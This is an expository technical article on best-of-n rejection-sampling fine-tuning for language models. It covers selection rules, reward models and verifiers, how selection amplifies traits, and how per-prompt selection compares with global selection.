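# Selection rules in best-of-n rejection sampling and the behaviors they amplify

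## How sampling, scoring and fine-tuning fit together

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improves a language model by training it on its own answers. Developers have the model write several answers to each prompt in a large set, rate them with an automatic scorer, and train the model on the good ones. They use this method to make chatbots more helpful and models better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. The method is probably popular largely because it needs few human-written answers and little infrastructure beyond that of ordinary training.

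A selection rule determines which of the sampled answers are used for fine-tuning. It might keep the best answer to each prompt, the best answers in the whole collection, or every answer that passes a test. Each rule produces a different training set from the same collection, and a model learns different behavior from each.

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means drawing from an easy distribution and discarding some draws so that the rest follow a distribution that is hard to sample directly. In the textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert matches the easy distribution to the current model's output, the hard one to high-quality answers, and the rejection step to the scorer. The parallel is loose because the statistical procedure sets the probability of accepting each draw so that the accepted draws follow the target distribution, while keeping the top answer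 out of ten doesn't guarantee this.

### One cycle

A cycle starts with choosing M prompts. The simplest source is the set developers already used to teach the model to follow instructions, though Lambert warns that reusing all of it can cause some overfitting. For mathematics and code, the prompts are problems with known answers or ready-made tests.

The model then writes N completions for each prompt. It draws one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give a different completion each time. The temperature setting controls how varied the draws are. If it is too low, the N completions are nearly identical, which leaves little to choose between. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, a set of slides that accompanies the textbook, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual temperature and 10 to 30 or more as the usual N.

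The number of completions drawn per prompt varies. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, drew 32 per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, while the Tencent team behind *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, drew four. The best sampling temperature can also change during training. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers found that the top-scoring answers from a chat model already trained on preferences were best at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, and that they had to readjust the temperature as training went on.

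All M × N completions together make up the pool. The scorer gives each of them a number, and the numbers form a matrix R with one row per prompt and one column per sample. Lambert uses a small example with five prompts and four completions each:

| R | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
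| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The entry $r_{i,j}$ of R is the score of the j-th completion for the i-th prompt. The samples are in arbitrary order, so the columns have no meaning of their own. A selection rule chooses which entries of R to keep. Per-prompt selection keeps the largest entry in each row, global selection keeps the K largest entries in the whole matrix, and a correctness filter, which applies when the scores are only 0 and 1, keeps every 1.

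Fine-tuning comes last. Developers treat the selected prompt-completion pairs as if a person had written the completions, and train the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. For a prompt x and a completion y made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. Training lowers the loss by making each token of the completion more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum leaves out the prompt's own tokens, so the model learns to produce answers and gets no practice in producing questions.

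The score does not appear in this loss. A selected completion that scored 0.6 has the same weight as one that scored 0.9, and a rejected completion has zero weight. Training therefore pushes the model away from bad answers only as a side effect, because raising the probability of some text lowers the probability of other text. Singh and colleagues show this by writing the objective as the average of $r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the pool, with r equal to 1 for a correct completion and 0 for a wrong one.

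The same expression appears in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model directly to raise its expected score. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) derives the gradient of the expected number of correct answers, the direction in which to change the weights to increase it. Each sampled completion's term in the gradient is multiplied by 1 if its answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong, which has the same effect as discarding the wrong completions. The scorer affects the finished model only by determining which completions are kept.

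### Reward models and verifiers

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Its training data are pairs of completions for the same prompt, with a judgment from a person or another AI system about which is better. The link between scores and judgments is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers one completion to the other at

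$$P(y_{\text{win}} \succ y_{\text{lose}} \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{win}}) - r(x, y_{\text{lose}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded judgments:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{win}}) - r(x, y_{\text{lose}})\big).$$

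The loss depends on the difference between the scores of two completions of the same prompt x, so adding five points to every score for that prompt would leave the loss unchanged. The training data thus determine how scores compare within a row of R, but not how they compare between rows. Scores may still be somewhat comparable across prompts, because one network scores all the prompts and may generalize sensibly between them, but the loss does not require this. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) goes further and calls comparison across prompts "meaningless" for reward models of this type.

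The scale of reward scores is arbitrary. Dong and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger reward model on the same preference data. To bring their starting chat model's average score to about zero, they had to subtract 4.82 from the smaller reward model's scores and 14.4 from the larger one's. A shift that is the same for all prompts doesn't change any ranking, but one that differs from prompt to prompt distorts the ranking when someone ranks completions for different prompts in one list.

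Reward models are also often wrong. On pairs that Dong and colleagues had kept out of training, the smaller model scored the human-preferred answer higher 75.8% of the time and the larger one 81.7%. In *Llama 2*, Meta's reward models were most accurate where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, and their accuracy fell steadily as the answers became more alike. This is a problem when choosing among many samples from a single model, because the leading candidates will often resemble each other.

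A verifier checks a completion and returns pass or fail. For mathematics, it usually compares the final answer with a known one. Singh and colleagues did this on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with 7,500 training questions. For programming, they ran the code against test cases on the 2,342 introductory training problems in the APPS benchmark. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) verifies much longer tasks built from real changes to public software projects. The tests added with the original change must go from failing to passing, and the project's older tests must keep passing. A single failed test makes the score 0.

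With a verifier, R contains only zeros and ones. A row may contain thirty ones, in which case no single completion is best. But a pass means much the same in every row, unlike a reward-model score. Answer matching and unit tests check only the end product, not the reasoning that led to it. Relying on them assumes that reasoning which reaches the correct answer is of better quality than reasoning which does not, as Zelikman and colleagues state explicitly.

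Many systems mix the two kinds of scorer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* used graded scores for tasks that allow partial success, such as scoring a predicted box around an object by its overlap with the true box, and required scores to meet a threshold that varied by task. A second language model then rejected completions with incoherent or repetitive reasoning. Finally, the method favored prompts whose surviving samples agreed on the answer, to guard against lucky guesses.

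### Picking an answer and training on it

Sampling n completions and keeping the highest-scoring one, known as best-of-n, is also useful without any training. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used it this way in *WebGPT*, a system that answered questions with the help of a web browser. They call the step "rejection sampling", but it happened at inference, when the finished system was answering. The model wrote 4, 16 or 64 answers, a reward model ranked them, and the top one became the system's answer. Human judges preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model produced answers that judges preferred to that baseline 58% of the time.

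Sampling and scoring don't change the model's weights, so every new question requires another 64 answers. Fine-tuning on the selected completions requires that sampling only once, for the training data, and is meant to bring the model's single answers closer to what the best of many used to be. Much of the literature uses the same name for both methods, which causes confusion. Lambert's chapter, for example, lists WebGPT among the works that use rejection sampling, then defines the method as one that includes fine-tuning.

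The distinction between inference and fine-tuning matters a good deal for selection rules. At inference there is one prompt at a time, so R has a single row, and Lambert points out that taking the best in the row is then the same as taking the best overall. The two rules can give different results only when selecting from many prompts' completions for a training set. A bad pick caused by a scoring error spoils one answer at inference, but in fine-tuning it becomes an example for the model to imitate.

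### Repeating the cycle

After fine-tuning, developers can sample from the improved model and repeat the process. This is called expert iteration, a term from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which applied the method to the board game Hex. The "apprentice" was a neural network that chose moves quickly, and the "expert" was a slow search program that played out thousands of simulated games before each move. The apprentice trained on the expert's moves, and the search then used the new apprentice to decide which lines of play to explore, which made the expert stronger. The search with a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one.

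In the language-model version, the expert is the model itself, sampled many times, plus a scorer that chooses among the attempts, with no separate search program. Anthony and colleagues observe that the expert's advantage over the apprentice limits how much the apprentice can gain in one iteration. The same must hold here, so another round can improve the model only a little when the selected completions are hardly better than typical ones.

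Zelikman and colleagues brought the loop to written reasoning in 2022, citing expert iteration as an inspiration. Their model attempted each question once (N = 1), and they kept the attempts that reached the right answer. When the model failed, they showed it the answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. On a test of commonsense questions, their 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5%, while a model thirty times larger, trained directly on the answers, scored 73.0%.

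Several groups adapted the loop to chat models and larger problem sets in 2023. Dong and colleagues sampled K completions per prompt, fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward, and repeated until the reward stopped rising. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023), Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues fine-tuned several times on each batch of samples, raising the score threshold each time. Singh and colleagues simplified this method by using pass-or-fail scores.

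*Llama 2* is the best-known industrial case. Meta trained five successive chat models with human preference data. It used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning up to the fourth, then added PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples, and the smaller ones trained on its selected answers.

Reinforcement learning has since taken over much of this work, but rejection sampling is still used alongside it. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how ByteDance's researchers combined the two. After each round of reinforcement learning, they gathered new and harder prompts, collected the answers that their verifiers passed, and added them to the fine-tuning data for the next starting model. They had done this four times by the time of the report. In 2026, the Tencent team used its reinforcement-learned model to generate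 reasoning examples, kept about a million of them, and retrained from an earlier checkpoint. It stopped after one pass, which it found sufficient.

Zhang and colleagues published Marathoner in September 2026. It is a small model for programming jobs that take hours, and its training starts with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The pool came from 50,000 single tasks and another 3,000 that each chained five tasks together. Kimi K3, a much stronger model, attempted them through three harnesses, the programs that let a model run commands and edit files. The number of trajectories (complete records of an attempt) that passed every test was similar for each:

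| Harness | Trajectories kept |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,159 |
| Codex | 13,583 |
| OpenClaw | 13,078 |
| Total | 40,820 |

Even if each of those trajectories had solved a different task, more than 12,000 of the 53,000 tasks would have no example in the training set. The real number is probably much higher, since tasks that are easy in one harness tend to be easy in another. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss partly a benefit, because a task that Kimi K3 solved is unlikely to be broken. However, the filter can't separate broken tasks from hard ones, so it drops both.

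Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods in preference fine-tuning" and adds that it has no canonical implementation and no agreed explanation of why it works so well. Companies mostly use trial and error to choose the prompts, the reward model and where the step fits among other training stages. Lambert also knows of no fully open reproduction of the reward-model version, and suspects that training the reward model involves some subtle tricks.

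## What keeping the best of n does to the answers for one prompt

For a single prompt, best-of-n changes how often each possible answer comes up but doesn't create new answers. The size of the change depends only on n and on where the answer ranks among everything the model might write for that prompt.

Let π(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and F(y) the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score below y. F is the answer's percentile written as a fraction, so a median answer has F = 0.5. Suppose y comes up on the first of n draws. It wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability $F(y)^{n-1}$. But y could equally have come up on any of the other draws, which gives n ways to win. With no ties, the distribution of winners is therefore

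$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y) = n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}\,\pi(y),$$

which is the form that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work from. The factor $nF^{n-1}$ is a multiplier on the answer's original probability. With n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as common, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times rarer. The multiplier can't exceed n, and at n = 16 it falls below 1 for everything under the 83rd percentile, so about five-sixths of the model's answers become less common.

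The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so the arbitrary scale and offsets of reward-model scores don't affect the result as long as the comparison is between answers to the same prompt.

### Top-k and threshold rules

A pass/fail filter removes the failing answers and scales up the rest equally. If a share w of the model's answers pass, then

$$\pi_{\text{pass}}(y) = \begin{cases} \pi(y)/w & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ fails.} \end{cases}$$

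This is the original distribution conditioned on passing. If a model solves a problem by algebra three times as often as by geometry, and both solutions always pass, the ratio stays three to one after filtering. A reward-model threshold works the same way, with w equal to the share of answers that reach it.

Keeping the top k of n lies between best-of-n and a threshold. An answer survives if fewer than k of the other n − 1 draws beat it, and the binomial formula gives the chance of that. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, write it as

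$$a_k(y) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n-1}{j} F(y)^{\,n-1-j}\,\big(1-F(y)\big)^{j}.$$

The multiplier is this chance times n/k. For k = 1 it reduces to $nF^{n-1}$, and for k = n it is 1 everywhere, since nothing is thrown away. The table compares three rules by the multiplier they apply to answers of different rank:

| Percentile of the answer | Best of 16 | Top 4 of 16 | Threshold that a quarter of answers pass |
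|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.0005 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 70th | 0.08 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 80th | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 90th | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 99th | 13.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

Top-4 and the threshold both keep a quarter of the samples on average, but top-4's cutoff varies with the batch, so it sometimes keeps a middling answer from a weak one. Neither rule favors an excellent answer much over a good one. Best-of-16 favors higher scores all the way to the top of the range, which helps if the scorer ranks the best answers correctly but otherwise hurts.

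### How far the winners move from the original model

The usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the multiplier over the selected answers. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A divergence of zero means that selection changed nothing.

For best-of-n the calculation takes two steps. The logarithm of the multiplier is log n + (n − 1) log F. The percentile of a random answer is uniform between 0 and 1, so the winner's percentile is the largest of n uniform draws, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. Together these give

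$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{best}} \,\|\, \pi) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The scorer ranks the best of n answers above one fresh answer from the original model with probability n/(n + 1). All n + 1 answers are equally likely to rank highest, and n of them belong to the best-of-n side.

| n | Percentile above which answers become more common | Win rate against one fresh answer | KL divergence (nats) |
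|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63rd | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 83rd | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 94th | 98.5% | 3.17 |

Each doubling of the number of samples, n, adds at most 0.69 nats to the winners' KL divergence from the original model, so they move away from it slowly. The win rates apply to comparisons made with the scorer used in selection. Human judges in WebGPT preferred the best of 64 only 68% of the time, partly because a reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want.

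Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability $1 - 0.5^n$. This is at most double its original probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

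The derivation goes wrong when the same answer is likely to appear more than once in the n draws. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 64 and no answer more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. Long free-form answers easily meet this condition. Short factual answers don't, and when Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

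Ties also limit how far best-of-n can move the distribution of answers. If a verifier passes 80% of a model's answers to an easy problem, picking a passing answer at random moves the distribution by at most log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, for any n.

Gui and colleagues derived the distribution with the highest possible win rate at each level of divergence and found that best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point lower, with the largest gap at n = 2. Thresholds do somewhat worse. A threshold with the same divergence as best-of-16 passes the top 16% of answers and has a win rate of 92.0%, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16.

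Beirami and colleagues point out that the comparison reverses if the constraint is computation. Sampling until an answer lands in the top sixteenth takes 16 draws on average, the same number as best-of-16, and wins 96.9% of the time. But it moves the distribution by 2.77 nats, against 1.84 for best-of-16. The choice therefore depends on how much a developer minds changes to the rest of the model's behavior.

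### How selection amplifies a trait

The same arithmetic applies to any trait of an answer, such as a closing summary, a bulleted list or a particular way of setting out a proof. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have some trait, and the scorer always ranks them above the other 90%. The winner lacks the trait only if all n draws lack it, so the share of winners with the trait is $1 - 0.9^n$. That is 34% for n = 4, 81% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 64. When n is large, a trait that was uncommon in the original model's answers therefore appears in nearly all of the training data, whether or not it makes answers better.

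Selection removes traits equally fast. If 90% of answers open with an apology and the scorer always ranks those last, the share of selected answers that open with one is $0.9^n$, which is 66% for n = 4 and 19% for n = 16.

Few traits determine the ranking so completely. More often a trait goes along with a higher score to some degree, as length does if the scorer tends to favor longer answers. Suppose the trait and the score both follow a normal distribution, with correlation ρ. Measured in standard deviations from its mean, the trait then equals ρ times the score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. Selection raises the score and leaves the average remainder at zero. The trait's mean among the winners therefore shifts by

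$$\rho \times \mathbb{E}[\text{largest of } n \text{ standard normal draws}],$$

and the expected maximum is 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34 for n = 4, 16 and 64.

If answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 80, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with score, the winners average about 225 words at n = 4, 242 at n = 16 and 256 at n = 64. The correlation alone produces this shift, whether longer answers are really more thorough or the scorer just rewards length. Going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the compute but increases the shift by only a third, so most of the effect is already present at modest n.

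Selection multiplies a trait's frequency in the pool, so it can't supply a trait that the pool lacks. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) point out that no algorithm, however sophisticated, can make progress by fine-tuning on correct answers if neither the model nor the engineer can produce them.

Selection can amplify a rare trait even when most prompts produce no sample that has it. A trait found in one answer per thousand is missing from all 64 samples for a given prompt about 94% of the time. But with 10,000 prompts, it should appear in the samples for about 620 of them. If the scorer always ranks answers with the trait first, one is kept for each of those prompts, and the trait goes from 0.1% of the model's answers to 6.2% of the training set. Repeated rounds of sampling could then raise it much further.

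### What fine-tuning on the winners teaches

With unlimited data, the fine-tuning loss is lowest when the trained model's distribution, $\pi_\theta$, equals the distribution that the selected answers came from. Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners therefore pushes the distribution of the model's single answers toward $\pi_{\text{best}}$, and fine-tuning on passing answers pushes it toward $\pi_{\text{pass}}$. Dong and colleagues describe their method as learning repeatedly from the current model's best-of-K policy.

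A real training set contains only one or a few selected answers per prompt, so the model has to learn from what the selected answers to many prompts have in common. The model probably learns a trait most readily when selection amplifies that trait across many prompts.

Fine-tuning on correct answers is a policy gradient, the reinforcement learning update for raising the expected score, in which correct answers get weight 1 and incorrect ones 0. In best-of-n, the winner gets weight 1 and the losers 0. At the start of fine-tuning, the average step is therefore n times the gradient of the expected value of $F(y)^{n-1}$, so it trains the model to raise the chance that its answer beats n − 1 draws from the original model.

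The equivalence is exact only for the first step on each batch, while the samples still come from the model being updated. Developers usually take several steps, which Zelikman and colleagues list as one of the ways STaR approximates a true policy gradient.

Another choice is whether to divide the summed gradients of the correct samples by the fixed number of samples drawn or by the number that are correct. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the number drawn optimizes the success probability p, while dividing by the number correct approximately optimizes log p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so for a single prompt the two differ only in step size. The choice matters when the training set contains prompts with different success rates.

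### Leaving out the penalty

Many reinforcement learning methods give bad answers negative weights instead of zero. In theory, this helps less than one might expect, because making good answers more likely already makes the others less likely. Averaged over fresh samples from the current model, rewards of +1 and −1 produce an update in the same direction as rewards of 1 and 0, with twice the step size. In practice, the two can differ because batches are small and developers reuse them.

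Negative weights can be dangerous when developers reuse a batch. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so an optimizer can improve the objective without end by driving a rejected answer's probability toward zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing negative examples avoids this failure by giving the objective an upper limit. However, the objective also favors keeping the model near the distribution that produced the samples, which limits its progress before developers must draw new ones.

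Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on mathematics problems. They drew four answers to each of 1,024 prompts per iteration and checked the final answers automatically. RAFT, in their version, trains only on the correct answers. RAFT++ also adjusts for the drift between the model that wrote the samples and the model being trained, and limits the size of that adjustment. Reinforce, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, uses rewards of +1 and −1. GRPO subtracts the prompt's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The scores are average accuracy in percent on three benchmarks:

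| Method | Wrong answers pushed down | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Training on correct answers alone accounts for most of the improvement. On the Qwen model, correcting for drift added 3.8 points, while GRPO scored 0.2 points higher than RAFT++. On the Llama model, plain Reinforce did worse than RAFT even though it penalizes wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that penalizing an entire solution for a wrong final answer may be too crude, since much of the solution may be sound. RAFT++ improved faster early in training, but GRPO overtook it as the model's answers became less varied.

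### Training toward the best-of-n distribution directly

In other experiments, fine-tuning on winners did poorly. Gui and colleagues found only marginal improvement over the original model when they trained on the best of eight answers. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) also found that the method gave a poor trade-off between reward and divergence. Both groups trained small models and scored open-ended text such as dialogues or movie reviews. Xiong and colleagues drew new samples throughout training and had a verifier, which may explain much of the difference in results. The target is right in either case, but the method ignores the information in all but one of the n answers.

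Gui and colleagues' alternative, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the n answers. From the formula for $\pi_{\text{best}}$ they calculated how much the log-probability gap between the best and worst answers should widen, on average, relative to the original model:

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}.$$

For n = 8 this is about 18 nats. One part of the loss trains the model to widen the gap by this amount. If used alone, the model can satisfy it by lowering the probability of both answers, as long as the worst one's falls further, and the lost probability tends to go to very long responses. A second part, ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer, prevents this.

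BoNBoN was tested on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with dialogue and summarization data. On dialogue, it reached a win rate of around 85%, not far below the 88.9% that exact best-of-8 sampling would give, with little change in response length. Two established preference-training methods, DPO and IPO, nearly doubled the average length at comparable win rates. These tests used an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth, so they show how well training copies the selection rule, not whether people would like the results.

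BOND, from Google DeepMind, takes a different route to the same target. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, begin with the observation that ordinary fine-tuning on winners minimizes $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{best}} \| \pi_\theta)$, the "forward" divergence. This is large when the model fails to cover answers that best-of-n would choose. The "backward" divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{best}})$, is large when the model gives answers that best-of-n would seldom choose, so minimizing it penalizes bad answers. Apart from a correction for repeated samples, it amounts to maximizing

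$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log F(y)\big] - \frac{1}{n-1}\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi).$$

This has the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward is the logarithm of the answer's percentile, and n sets the strength of the penalty. An answer at the 1st percentile gets a reward of −4.6, a median answer −0.7 and one at the 99th percentile −0.01, so avoiding terrible answers raises the reward much more than turning good answers into excellent ones.

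Sessa and colleagues tested both divergences on summaries of news articles, with n = 8. Training on the forward divergence alone gave lower reward percentiles than training on the backward divergence. An equal mix of the two matched the backward divergence on percentiles and reduced both divergences. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, needs only two comparison samples per prompt, drawn from a slowly updated copy of the model. A new answer gets a penalty of log 16 only if it scores below both samples. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, the same as under the log-percentile reward. Google used J-BOND to fine-tune its Gemma 1.1 models.

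Amini and colleagues independently derived nearly the same objective, using only the backward divergence. In their movie-review test, their method produced half the points on the frontier between win rate and divergence. Exact best-of-n sampling did better than every model trained to imitate it.

### Every selection rule implies a reward

Anil and colleagues extended this link between selection and reinforcement learning to other selection rules in October 2025, under the name GRAFT. Let a(y) be the chance that a rule keeps answer y when y is among the samples. The kept answers then follow a distribution proportional to π(y)·a(y). Reinforcement learning with reward r and a KL penalty of strength α has a known optimum, proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$. The two match when

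$$\frac{r(y)}{\alpha} = \log a(y).$$

Choosing a selection rule therefore amounts to choosing a reward, even if the developer never writes one down. For best-of-n, the implied reward is (n − 1) log F(y). For a pass/fail filter, it is zero for passing answers and minus infinity for failing ones, so filtering leaves the relative probabilities of correct solutions unchanged. For top-k, it is the logarithm of the binomial sum given earlier.

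None of these equals the scorer's original reward. The statistical version of rejection sampling does reproduce it, by keeping each answer with probability $e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\alpha}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. This is rarely practical because it keeps so few answers. With α = 0.5, an answer three points below the maximum is kept about one time in 400. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies this low acceptance rate as the method's main difficulty, especially for high-dimensional data. Best-of-n always keeps an answer, but it reshapes the reward. The reshaping may matter less for long answers. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-n approaches the optimum for the original reward as answers grow longer, if n grows exponentially with their length.

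The GRAFT result describes the distribution of answers a rule keeps, and a model fine-tuned on a finite number of those answers will only approximate it. The paper's experiments used image and molecule generators, but the derivation doesn't depend on what the model generates. The result also lets developers choose a reward first and then derive a rule from it. For molecules, Anil and colleagues wanted valid structures without many duplicates, so they kept exactly one copy of each. If a valid structure appears five times in the pool, each copy has a one-in-five chance of being kept, so the implied reward is lower for structures the model already produces often.

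## Choosing the best per prompt or the best overall

A training set draws on thousands of prompts, so a developer has to decide whether an answer competes only with other answers to the same prompt or with everything in the pool. Per-prompt selection takes the highest score in each row of the matrix R:

$$S_{\text{prompt}} = \{(i,\ \arg\max_j r_{i,j}) : i = 1, \dots, M\}.$$

If $c_K$ is the K-th largest of all M × N scores and there are no ties, global selection keeps

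$$S_{\text{global}} = \{(i,j) : r_{i,j} \ge c_K\}.$$

A global threshold is the same rule as top-K with the cutoff chosen in advance, so the amount of data varies from pool to pool instead of the cutoff.

Lambert applies both rules to the five-by-four matrix shown earlier, with K = 5 so that the training sets are the same size:

| Prompt | Scores | Kept by per-prompt selection | Kept by global top 5 |
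|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

The only difference in the results is that global selection replaces prompt 5's best answer with the runner-up on prompt 3. This raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.78, the highest possible for five answers from this pool. But prompt 5 is no longer in the training set, and if it was the only question about tax law, the model gets no practice on tax law. Lambert notes in the lecture slides that the global rule optimizes for absolute quality but can favor easy prompts.

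Within a single prompt, global selection works like the threshold rule described earlier, but the share of answers that pass the cutoff varies by prompt. In the example, half of the answers to prompt 3 pass, and a quarter of those to prompts 1, 2 and 4.

Published recipes and software for reward models mostly use the per-prompt rule. Meta's researchers used it for *Llama 2* and took the gap between the highest and median scores among a prompt's samples as the potential gain from rejection sampling. The example settings in *Model Alignment by Rejection Sampling*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's training toolkit, draw eight answers per prompt and keep one. A component in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.topk* keeps the k highest-reward answers for each prompt.

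### The prompt-specific constant

The usual argument against global selection is that the Bradley-Terry loss, as explained earlier, doesn't fix how scores compare between prompts. A reward model r has the same loss as any model of the form

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x),$$

where the constant b(x) can be different for every prompt. More same-prompt comparisons can't determine which of the two models is right.

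Suppose training had produced a reward model that adds 0.55 to the score of every answer to prompt 5. That prompt's row becomes 1.05, 0.95, 0.85 and 1.15. Per-prompt selection still picks the fourth answer, so its training set doesn't change. The global top five now consists of all four answers to prompt 5 and the 0.9 answer to prompt 3. It covers two prompts instead of four, and the model trains on every answer it wrote to prompt 5, including the worst.

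Real reward models are unlikely to have offsets this arbitrary, and some of the difference between rows arises because a model answers some questions better than others. But a low row average can mean either that the answers are poor or that the reward model gives low scores to that kind of prompt, and comparing answers to the same prompt can't distinguish the two.

### How much the offsets matter

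In a simple model, the scores for each prompt's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average score varies normally between prompts with standard deviation s. The developer draws ten answers per prompt and keeps a tenth of the pool, either the best answer to each prompt or the top tenth overall.

Global selection then sets its cutoff at $1.28\sqrt{1+s^2}$ above the pool's average. The two rules can be compared by the share of prompts with at least one surviving answer, and by how far the survivors lie above the average answer to their own prompt. The second quantity measures what the model can learn about answering a given question better. This distance is $1.75/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ for global selection, while for the best of ten it is 1.54 regardless of the offsets.

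| Spread of row averages (s) | Prompt coverage, global | Lead over own prompt's average, global | Lead, best of 10 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.78 | 1.54 |

Even in the top row, where the prompts are identical, global selection drops 35% of them through luck alone. Each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being selected, so all ten miss with probability $0.9^{10}$. In return, the selected answers are better, because global selection can keep two or three excellent answers from one prompt and none from a prompt that produced no excellent ones.

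That advantage disappears once s exceeds about 0.55. Beyond this point, global selection often keeps answers because their prompts score high. It makes little difference here whether the offsets are arbitrary or reflect real differences in quality. If the row average is high because the question is easy, the kept answers are good, but the model would usually have written something about as good without the selection.

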